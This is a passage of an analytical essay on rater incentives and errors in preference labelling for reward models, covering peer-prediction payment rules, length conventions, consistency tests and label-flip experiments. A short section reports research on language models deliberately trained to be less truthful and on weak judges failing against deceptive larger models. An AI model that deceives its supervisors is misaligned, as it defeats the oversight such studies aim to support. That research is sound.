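In the first treatment, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to doing so. Their average earnings were 1.13, well above what they would have earned by reporting honestly. The second treatment added a coordination problem that was supposed to stop this, but players solved it by claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common at 55% of candies. Players wrote in the exit survey that they had chosen that claim for this reason.

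Making uniform claims unattractive stopped them but did not make players honest. More than half of the players in the third treatment used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because the payment table was too complicated. In the fourth, 26% always claimed M&M's by the end, even though a whole group doing so would earn almost nothing. That group comes closer to coordination failure in the economists' sense, although its average earnings of 0.57 were slightly above the 0.50 for honest play.

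No game in the third or fourth treatment ended with everyone honest. Such games would be rare even if a fifth of players were honest, because four players chosen at random would then all be honest only about once in 600 games. The share of individual players who were honest is a fairer comparison, and it was still far lower than under flat pay.

### How much of this carries over to raters

Besides being paid differently, members of the control group played alone and saw nobody else's claims, while the other players had partners and a table summarising the claims in earlier rounds. The drop from 67% honest to between 15% and 20% could come from any of these differences. A flat-pay group with partners and the same table would have isolated the effect of the payment rule. Gao, Mao and colleagues also ran the treatments in sequence and used the earlier results to design the later ones.

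They acknowledge that repeated play with the same partners made coordination easier, and they suggest reshuffling the groups every round. Raters usually can't see each other's labels, so a convention should form more slowly among them. But Mechanical Turk workers often discuss tasks on web forums, where one post about which answers win bonuses could serve the same purpose as the table of past claims.

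Kong and colleagues also object that reporting a candy takes almost no effort and that nobody told the players honesty was an equilibrium. A real buyer would ask raters to be honest, whereas the candy instructions stressed that any claim was acceptable and that the clown could not check it.

The point about effort matters most. In the experiment, naming the candy on the screen was probably the easiest thing to do under flat pay, but in real labelling the easiest thing is to click without reading. Agreement pay might therefore improve on flat pay in real labelling, and the experiment cannot rule this out. But if reading is hard work, raters also have more reason to adopt a convention that lets them skip it.

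Other studies have mixed results. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a survey in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when it used the Bayesian truth serum, a rule under which people also predict others' answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions an experiment in which uniform answers did not seem to be a problem. But its participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on the same one than with preference labels, which have only two possible values, like the candies.

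### Paying nothing for uniform answers

Shnayder and colleagues explain a rule by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh that uses several tasks so that raters earn nothing by giving the same answer every time. A rater earns 1 point if her answer on a shared task matches another rater's. She loses 1 point if her answer on a second task matches that rater's answer on a third, unrelated task. The penalty measures how often the two would match by habit alone.

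Suppose two honest raters both answer "yes" on 40% of shared tasks, both answer "no" on 30%, and differ on the other 30%. They match on 70% of these tasks. Each answers "yes" 55% of the time, so their answers on unrelated tasks match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. They earn the difference, an average of 0.195 points. Raters who always answer "yes" match on every task, shared or unrelated, and earn zero.

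The rule assumes that the tasks are interchangeable before anyone looks at them, as pictures from one pile might be. Comparisons between answers aren't interchangeable, because their results constrain one another. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this connection into a payment rule. One rater compares A with B. The buyer then finds two other raters, one who compared a third answer, C, with B, and one who compared C with A. Each label is +1 if the rater picked the first answer named in her pair and −1 if she picked the second. The first rater's payment is

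s_i s_j − s_i s_k

where s_i is her own label, s_j is the label for C against B, and s_k is the label for C against A. She gets a bonus for agreeing with the second rater and a penalty for agreeing with the third, which looks arbitrary until one lists the cases:

| The other two labels | Pay for picking A | Pay for picking B |
|---|---|---|
| C beats B but loses to A | 2 | −2 |
| C beats A but loses to B | −2 | 2 |
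| C beats both | 0 | 0 |
| C loses to both | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the other two raters' labels together rank the answers A, C, B, so the first rater earns money for putting A above B. In the next row, their labels give the ranking B, C, A, so she earns money for putting B above A. In the last two rows, their labels don't imply any ranking between A and B, and she earns nothing either way. Adding a fixed $2 to every payment would keep the total from falling below zero without changing which label is best for her.

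### Why honesty comes out ahead

Chen and colleagues assume that comparisons have *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if A beats C more than half the time and C beats B more than half the time, then A beats B more often than A beats C or C beats B. The Bradley-Terry model has this property because its odds multiply. If A beats C and C beats B each 60% of the time, A beats B 69% of the time.

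They also assume that raters are alike before they see the answers, so that one rater's opinion is informative about the others'. If the first rater prefers A to B, this is evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so an unknown third answer is more likely to beat B than to beat A. She is therefore more likely to agree with the second rater than with the third, and the bonus exceeds the penalty on average. If she prefers B, the same argument holds with A and B swapped. Reporting honestly is therefore her best reply when the others are honest.

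If the others answer without regard to their opinions, the second and third raters' labels have the same distribution, and the bonus and penalty cancel on average. If everyone uses the same strategy, based partly on opinion and partly on chance, a rater will choose a label by chance only if both labels pay her the same. The proof shows that this happens only if the shared strategy ignores opinions. The remaining possibility is that everyone reports the opposite of what they think. Reversing all three labels leaves the payment unchanged, so raters earn the same as they would if everyone were honest.

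Chen and colleagues call a rule with these properties *symmetrically strongly truthful*. Under such a rule, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, although raters earn the same if they all reverse their labels. The definition doesn't cover equilibria in which raters use different strategies. Chen and colleagues consider these unlikely because they require complex coordination.

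*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no payment rule in a large class can always pay raters strictly more for honest answers than for a shared relabelling of them, such as reversing every label. This is the same reversal problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but in practice raters would need an extraordinary degree of coordination to reverse every label.

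To apply the rule, the buyer needs labels on both linking pairs for every pair of interest. This multiplies the number of pairs by at most six, but each rater still has to judge only one pair.

### Sushi and Lady Gaga

To test the rule on real preferences, Chen and colleagues took 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and calculated what each person would have earned. With the recorded rankings, over 75% of people had positive average payments. With everyone's comparisons replaced by random bits, about half did. A person also tended to earn less when only their own comparisons were randomized.

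They test a version of the rule for social networks on a second dataset, which covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. This version gives each user a bonus for agreeing with a friend and a penalty for agreeing with a non-friend, on the assumption that friends have similar tastes. The question was whether the user listens to Lady Gaga. Recorded answers earned 0.37 on average, and random answers earned almost nothing.

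These are replays of old data. Nobody received a payment, so raters had no reason to look for a better strategy. Random answering is also the weakest alternative a rater could choose. Chen and colleagues restricted the sushi sample to women aged 30 to 49 with a similar regional background, to avoid large differences in taste, but they report that the results held in other groups.

When raters' tastes differ widely, paying for agreement can penalise honest answers. Suppose 70% of raters firmly rank three answers A, C, B, and 30% rank them B, C, A. A rater who knows she is in the minority loses 80 cents on average by honestly picking B over A, and gains 80 cents by picking A. Chen and colleagues warn about polarised preferences for this reason. A developer who wants to know how opinion divides is better off paying no bonus than one that leads minority raters to misreport their preferences.

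The theory also assumes that raters care only about their average pay. It doesn't cover the shop owner, who would give up some of his bonus to promote dry cleaning. Nor does it cover a rater who earns a prize only if her score passes a threshold, because she may prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of passing. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that without strong assumptions, no existing rule naturally keeps honesty the best strategy for every payment that rises with the score. They propose a new rule for questions with two answers.

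### What a length convention earns

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers only strategies in which a rater's label depends on her own opinion and on chance. It doesn't cover choosing the longer answer, because that strategy also uses the answers' length, which every rater can see.

In a small example, three answers have a true order of quality, and all six orders are equally likely. An honest label is right 75% of the time. The answers also differ in length, which is unrelated to quality and which raters judge without error.

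If all the raters judge by length, their labels fit one exact order. According to the table of cases, a rater then earns $2 when C's length is between those of A and B, and nothing otherwise. C's length is in between a third of the time, so she earns 2/3 of a dollar on average.

Honest raters earn money in the corresponding cases for quality, but their mistakes reduce the payment. If a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, an honest rater who is right 75% of the time averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per label. Each term of the payment multiplies two labels, so honest raters earn 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of what they would earn with perfect judgement.

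| What all the raters do | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Judge honestly and are right 75% of the time | 1/6 |
| Always pick the first answer named | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 2/3 |

The rule removes the profit from constant answers, as its designers intended. But going by length pays four times as much as honesty. It is also an equilibrium, because a rater who knows that the others go by length loses 2/3 of a dollar on average by picking the shorter answer. The gap narrows when raters are more accurate. Honesty earns 43 cents at 90% accuracy, but it would earn the full 67 cents only if raters were never wrong. The several-task rule has the same weakness. With balanced answers and 75% accuracy, going by length earns 0.5 points under that rule, again four times the 0.125 points that honesty earns.

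The convention needs few followers to become attractive. If a share f of the other raters go by length and the rest are honest, going by length earns f × 2/3 and honesty earns (1 − f) × 1/6. The two are equal when f is 0.2. A rater who suspects that more than a fifth of the others go by length can therefore expect to earn more by doing the same, and she also saves the time she would have spent reading.

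### Cheap signals

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that a payment rule cannot guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if it uses only the raters' reports and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how honest judgements are distributed. For any such rule, there are settings in which another equilibrium pays every rater at least as much as honesty does, and pays some of them more. In their running example, students grade each other's essays. All the students can easily see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors, so they could agree on any of these features instead of judging what the teacher wants judged, and the rule cannot distinguish one kind of agreement from the other.

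Their remedy is to have a trusted evaluator grade a random fraction of the essays and to pay raters for agreeing with the evaluator on those. On the rest, the teacher could pay raters either for agreeing with their peers or a fixed amount. The fixed-payment scheme is equivalent to using golden questions that raters can't recognise. It needs fewer checks than the peer scheme if the peer-prediction rule meets a certain condition, which all the suitable rules they knew of did.

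Suppose a rater earns a dollar each time her answer matches a trusted label, and the trusted labels are always right. If she reads a pair carefully, which takes effort worth 5 cents to her, she picks the right answer 75% of the time. Picking the answer by length takes no effort and is right half the time. Reading therefore earns her an average of 25 cents more on each pair the buyer checks against a trusted label. If unchecked pairs pay a fixed amount, reading is worthwhile once the buyer checks more than 20% of pairs. If unchecked pairs instead pay a dollar for matching another rater, raters who all go by length match every time, while honest raters match only 62.5% of the time. The buyer then has to check more than 68% of pairs before an honest group earns more than a group that goes by length, and most of those checks only offset the incentive created by paying for agreement.

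The reward for honest work under these rules also depends on how often careful people disagree. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several rules on three million peer assessments from the online course provider edX. The gain from effort was fairly low under all of them, because peers often disagreed. The simulations used existing grades, so they don't show how students would have responded to the incentives.

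### Language models as participants

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models that answer questions. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

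If reading the second answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. An answer that doesn't help the expert scores zero.

Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, which malicious training had made less truthful, to prefer answers that scored high under peer prediction to answers that scored low. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Peer prediction worked best when the gap in size was large, whereas a model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing on answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

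The result is encouraging for cases where the supervisor is weaker than the participants, but it is weaker evidence about conventions among raters. The models wrote answers rather than choosing between them, and they trained on a fixed set of 120,000 pairs, so they had little chance to find a shared shortcut by trial and error. The theorem behind the method treats a dishonest report as a transformation of the participant's private answer, so it also doesn't cover a rule based on some other visible feature. Models that learned from similar text could share many such features.

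### Signs of coordination in the labels

A developer who suspects that a bonus for agreement has created a convention can look for a visible feature that predicts the labels better under the bonus than under flat pay. Edited pairs, like those in the earlier length example, can help confirm the convention.

Agreement and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. To measure accuracy, the developer needs pairs with a known right label, for instance from an assigned preference. Suppose again that honest raters are right 75% of the time, that length is unrelated to the right label, and that some raters choose by length.

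| Share going by length | Two raters agree | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 70% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 65% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Once more than 40% of raters choose by length, agreement is higher than when everyone was honest, but accuracy is much lower. Confusion that makes raters click at random lowers both, and more careful reading raises both. The length convention is easy to mistake for confusion when only 20% of raters follow it, because they often disagree with everyone else, which slightly lowers agreement.

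Even a small convention of favoring length becomes visible when the pairs are split into *aligned pairs*, where the longer answer is correct, and *conflict pairs*, where the shorter one is. When 20% of raters simply choose the longer answer, accuracy is 80% on aligned pairs and 60% on conflict pairs. Random clicking would reduce accuracy equally on both.

A taste for long answers, or a habit of choosing them, could produce the same split. Unlike these, coordination depends on what a rater expects others to do. If she knows that her partner's answers are already fixed and follow the assigned preference, matching them no longer gives her a reason to choose by length, so an effect that came from coordination should disappear.

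## Finding confusion by asking again, rewording and swapping

A developer can look for confusion without changing anyone's pay by asking a rater the same thing in several ways that shouldn't change her answer. Ghafouri and colleagues list four such tests: the same item at a later time, the same content in other words, the same two answers in the opposite order, and several items that bear on one value. A rater who has a firm view and understands the task should pass all four. A failure means that something else affected at least one of her labels, but it doesn't show what.

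### Asking again later

In this test, the same rater judges some pairs twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a set of labels costs $5,000, repeating 5% of the items adds $250.

Twenty repeats are enough to spot a rater who guesses. If the developer accepts anyone who gives the same answer on at least 15 of them, a rater who flips a coin passes 2% of the time, and one who repeats her answer 90% of the time passes 99% of the time. Finer distinctions need more repeats, because a rater who matches on 14 of 20 could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

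*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of these, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this difference could be chance. They could also choose "about the same", so in some of the other 24 comparisons they may have become indifferent rather than switched to the other answer.

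Leaving ties aside, the calculation used for the earlier table shows that 68% repeat agreement fits both raters who pick their favourite 80% of the time and raters who have a firm view on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two groups, because both would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. With a fourth round, they would differ slightly, with the first group giving the same answer every time on 41% of pairs and the second on 44%.

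The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" choices. This removes some noise, but it also removes sincere mild preferences.

Stable totals don't show that individual raters are consistent, so a retest is still needed. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI answers, split its human labels into random halves and found that they gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 out of 1. Two large halves of the wavering population in the earlier table would also agree, at about 70% for A, even though each rater gives a different answer 42% of the time when asked again. The reward model's accuracy can't replace a retest either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that accuracy hardly changes until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

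### Conflicting scores in existing data

Most datasets contain few deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for accidental ones. In PRISM, people scored AI answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted two scores from one rater on similar items as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

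Neither figure is a rate of self-contradiction. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the rater scored different answers to identical prompts and may have had good reason to score them differently. A wider search of PRISM in the paper's appendix gives an inconsistency rate of about 55%. People in PRISM saw several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of those inconsistencies may reflect which answer a person liked better.

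The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, a pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues classify as consistent elsewhere in the paper.

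In their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues used 44 cases in which a rater gave different scores to the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases into their four types.

| Type | Cases | Example of an answer | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
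| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified these cases mostly by content, without asking the raters. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they called all 18 cases with generic content non-attitudes. They then present the link between content and type as evidence for their scheme, but that link follows largely from how they sorted the cases. The rater who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been careless, or may have scored it relative to the other answers on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can look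 the same. They examined only repeats that had failed, so we can't use the 44 cases to estimate how often repeats fail.

A rater's scores can change even when her preference stays the same. If she gives answers A and B scores of 87 and 70 one day and 54 and 40 the next, she has lowered both scores by at least 30 points but still prefers A. Conflicting scores may therefore overstate how often the same people would reverse a preference label.

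### Rewording the content or the question

A rewording test needs two versions that ask for the same thing. The developer can show both versions to each rater at different times, or show each version to a different random group of raters. Separate groups cost less but reveal only changes in the average.

Comparing group averages would reveal inconsistent scoring in one of the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms but miss it in another. The first pair is two wordings of a question about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Among the raters who scored both versions, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. The second pair is two wordings of a question about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Here 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the increases and decreases cancelled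 out.

Across all three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points. Some of these scores would have changed even with identical wording, but we can't tell how many because nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice in the same words. A developer should therefore repeat some items word for word and check how many more failures the reworded items produce.

Whether two versions are equivalent is also a judgement, made here by one researcher. The first reactor prompt mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second mentions maximising power output, which may sound less malicious. Ghafouri and colleagues read a large gap between equivalent prompts as a sign of a constructed preference. For the reactor prompts, confusion seems at least as likely, since many people don't know what boron does in a reactor and may judge a prompt by how alarming its words are.

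A developer can also reword the instructions without changing their content. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators judged 650 data points under differently worded instructions, never judging the same item under two wordings in a row. Their agreement was about 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

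### Reversing the order

An order test needs no extra labels if the developer randomizes which answer appears on the left and records the order. Suppose 20% of labels come from people who always click the left answer, and everyone else picks A 70% of the time. A wins 76% of the time when it is on the left and 56% when it is on the right. The 20-point difference equals the share of labels from people who always click left.

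A developer who randomises the order but doesn't record it sees only the average, 66%, which looks like a slightly weaker preference for A. The comparison also misses raters who click at random, because they favour neither side.

Raters who see no difference between two answers may click the left one out of habit, so an order effect doesn't always mean that they are careless. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason.

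Developers can hide pairs of identical answers among the ordinary ones too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, and in the second round they gave identical answers the top score in 15 of 16 cases. The study also repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed, and raters' scores were highly stable. Testing delay and order together saves labels if the scores stay stable, but if they change, the developer can't tell which was responsible, so some repeats should keep the original order.

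### Comparing related items

A rater's labels on different items can also conflict. In the four PluriHarms pairs where one prompt was more harmful, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such raters had no real attitude, but add that some may have misread the scale.

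With preference labels, the equivalent failure is a circle, in which a rater picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, so a rater who guesses at random produces one 25% of the time. The test needs all three labels from the same person, because a group can form a circle even when none of its members does. If a third of raters rank the answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

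The 18.6% figure for flipped harm verdicts, mentioned earlier, comes from a looser comparison of related items. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of prompts the same rater had scored. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority verdict. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the less variable half of raters instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the more variable half. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts.

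Variation within a theme is a weak sign of confusion, because prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful. A rater who scores a mild, a moderate and a severe prompt 10, 50 and 90 varies more than one who scores them 85, 90 and 95, but may be more careful. The less variable half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the filter removed lenient raters, whether or not they were confused. Removing half the raters at random would flip some close verdicts too, so the 17 flips should be compared with the number flipped by random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

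### Could it all be inattention?

A simpler explanation for most of these failures is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. They also point out that inconsistency depends on the content and its wording. This is weaker evidence against inattention than it seems, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a political question.

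The third equivalent pair in PluriHarms allows a rough estimate of how often raters were inattentive. Both versions ask for public facts about executives at Goldman Sachs, and both received an average harm score of 6. Only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. If raters give a score of 6 when they are paying attention and a random score otherwise, inattention on about 4% of ratings would account for that 5%. On the reactor prompts, if attentive raters score both versions at 80, the same rate of inattention would give about 4% of raters a gap of more than 30 points, but 24% had one.

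Occasional random scoring therefore explains little of the reactor result, unless raters pay much less attention to technical prompts, which is possible because those prompts are harder to read. Careless raters who score everything low would also look consistent on the Goldman Sachs pair. A developer could test for hasty reading by hiding the buttons for the first minute on a random half of the repeated pairs. If raters contradict themselves less on those pairs, hasty reading caused some of the contradictions.

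### Swapping the answer after the choice

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone replaces the answer they chose. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed one answer labeled as their selection and asked them to explain why they chose it. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected.

Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs. One rater chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

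The 91% does not measure how many labels were wrong. Raters made their choice before the swap, so the swap could not change their reasons for it. A rater may sincerely prefer A and still fail to recognise, a moment later, that the text on the screen is B. She may also notice the mistake but say nothing because she assumes the website has a fault. Wu argues that silent detection makes no practical difference because rating platforms record only the label, but in ordinary labelling that label is the rater's original click, and nobody swaps the answer afterwards.

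The explanations show that many raters had not forgotten their choice.

| What the explanation described | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The rater said that this was not the answer she chose | 18 |
| The answer she had originally chosen | 69 |
| The swapped answer | 42 |
| Neither answer specifically, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check. Testing whether the original labels were stable would have required showing the pairs again and asking for a new choice, which the paper leaves to future work. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels, but the 91% does not estimate how many real labels are wrong. The experiment does give developers a reason not to rely on raters' explanations to check for confusion, because people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made.

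### When raters disagree but none is confused

Raters who disagree may each be consistent, like the divided population in the earlier table. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave stable scores when they saw a pair again, but their agreement with each other about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. A developer who treats disagreement as a sign of confusion will see the outvoted rater as mistaken, even if she would give the same answer every time.

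*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why raters disagree in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases with only slight preferences or ties. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes in four classes. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

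| Class | Causes | Examples of frequency, MultiPref / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% / 22% |
| Style | Length, format, complexity, aesthetic taste | Length: 38% / 44% |
| Refusals | Safety, the model's abilities, whether to refuse, how to refuse | How to refuse: 20% / 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes in the answers | 14% / 24% |

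Errors in this table are mistakes in the AI's answers, which some raters miss or consider less serious than others do, so the 14% and 24% are not rates of rater error. A rater who overlooks an invented fact is confused in the sense used here, but two raters who both notice it may disagree about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the same raters again. A disagreement over length could arise because some raters like detail and others don't, or because some follow a length convention while others judge the content.

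The researchers also found that ordinary reward models do not distinguish a split vote from a unanimous one. This is expected when a developer trains only on the majority's choice, because a vote of three to two is then recorded the same way as five to nothing. But training on every individual label did not solve the problem. If the score gap between two answers reflected agreement, pairs that divide raters would have smaller gaps than other pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all of MultiPref's labels gave a strongly divided pair the smaller gap in only 44% of comparisons with another pair, slightly worse than chance. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer raised this to about 62%.

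### Raters who pass every test

Asking a rater the same question again won't reveal a mistake the rater makes every time, and the other consistency tests often miss it too. The table below shows the results that six kinds of rater would produce if they judged each pair afresh. For the last column, the answers are assumed to appear on the left or right at random.

| Rater | Same choice when asked again | Same choice with the order reversed | Circles among three answers |
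|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Has a mild preference | 58% | 58% | 15% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks the left answer | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The mild rater ranks the answers A, B, C, and picks the better of two adjacent answers 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she then picks A over C 84% of the time, which gives the 15% in the last column.

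Her results are worse than those of the two raters at the bottom, although of the three, only she is reporting a real preference about what was asked. A developer who removes inconsistent raters may therefore lose people like her and keep people who follow a convention or misread the question.

Suppose a student writes that she has failed an exam and asks what to do. Answer A lists the dates for retaking it, and answer B mostly offers comfort. The developer wants the answer that would do the student the most good and asks raters which is more "helpful". One rater thinks comfort would do the student more good, but takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and picks A. A rewording test may miss this misunderstanding if the new version says "useful" and the rater takes that to mean "informative" too.

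To detect this, the developer has to reword the question to make its intended meaning explicit. If the question becomes which answer would do the student more good, counting comfort as well as information, this rater switches to B, while a rater who believes the dates would help more still picks A. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and looking for items that split groups of raters whose judgements are otherwise similar. The second method needs several items per criterion and information about the raters, and a split could still reflect a difference in values.

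Clearer instructions don't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge the answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well each rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences, given her knowledge and judgement. The developer needs evidence beyond the repeated labels to estimate that match. A rater who wants accurate advice but believes hot water is safe for wool will keep choosing the answer that ruins the jumper, and only someone who knows about wool can tell she is wrong.

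## What reward models learn from each kind of error

A rater who thinks hot water is safe for wool makes the same mistake on every question about washing jumpers, while a rater who mixes up the buttons can mislabel any pair of responses. Even if both give the same number of wrong labels, a reward model learns different things from them.

### Smaller gaps and tilted gaps

Suppose 20% of labels come from people who click at random, and everyone else chooses answer A over answer B 70% of the time. A's share is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 66%, and its lead in score falls from 0.85 to 0.66. If the 20% instead come from people who pick the longer answer, perhaps because they expect others to do so, A gets 76% of the labels when it is longer and 56% when it is shorter.

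| Pair | Gap without errors | Gap if 20% click at random | Gap if 20% pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer A, which is longer | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| 70% prefer A, which is shorter | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 55% prefer A, which is shorter | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| 50% prefer A, which is longer | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

Random clicks shrink every score gap toward zero but leave the more popular answer ahead. Raters who choose by length cause the reward model to score length itself. As a result, the model gives different scores to two equally liked answers in the bottom row and puts the less popular answer ahead in the row above it.

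More labels help only with random clicks. In the pair where 55% prefer the shorter answer, A, suppose 20% of raters click at random. The longer answer, B, still gets more of the first 100 labels about 18% of the time, but with 10,000 labels this practically never happens. If 20% instead always pick the longer answer, B gets more of the first 100 labels about 87% of the time, and with 10,000 it is practically certain to. Most datasets have only a few labels per pair, but a reward model pools many similar pairs, so the same reasoning applies.

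Random clicks shrink the gaps between scores, and even unlimited labels don't restore them. A developer can partly compensate by lowering the penalty τ in reinforcement learning, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling τ. The correction can't be exact because larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. In this example, a pair that splits 70/30 keeps 78% of its gap, and one that splits 95/5 keeps 62%.

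Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't show whether a reward model is rewarding length. If the same kinds of people labelled the test pairs, some of them picked the longer answer there too, and predicting those choices raises the model's accuracy.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested random errors by adding them to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting datasets, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). All the models then ranked the same 8,552 unaltered test pairs.

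The average margin, meaning the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, fell by half at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy hardly moved at first. These are the figures for DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

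This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, since random errors shrink gaps before they reverse them. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would lose half its gap when 15% of labels were swapped on a pair that splits 95/5, and when 24% were swapped on one that splits 70/30. DeBERTa's 16.3% lies in that range, so it doesn't suggest unusual fragility. Gemma's 32.6% is harder to explain, because a perfect fit would at least halve any gap by 25%. Either the training fell short of a perfect fit or the curve Wu drew through five swap levels is a little off.

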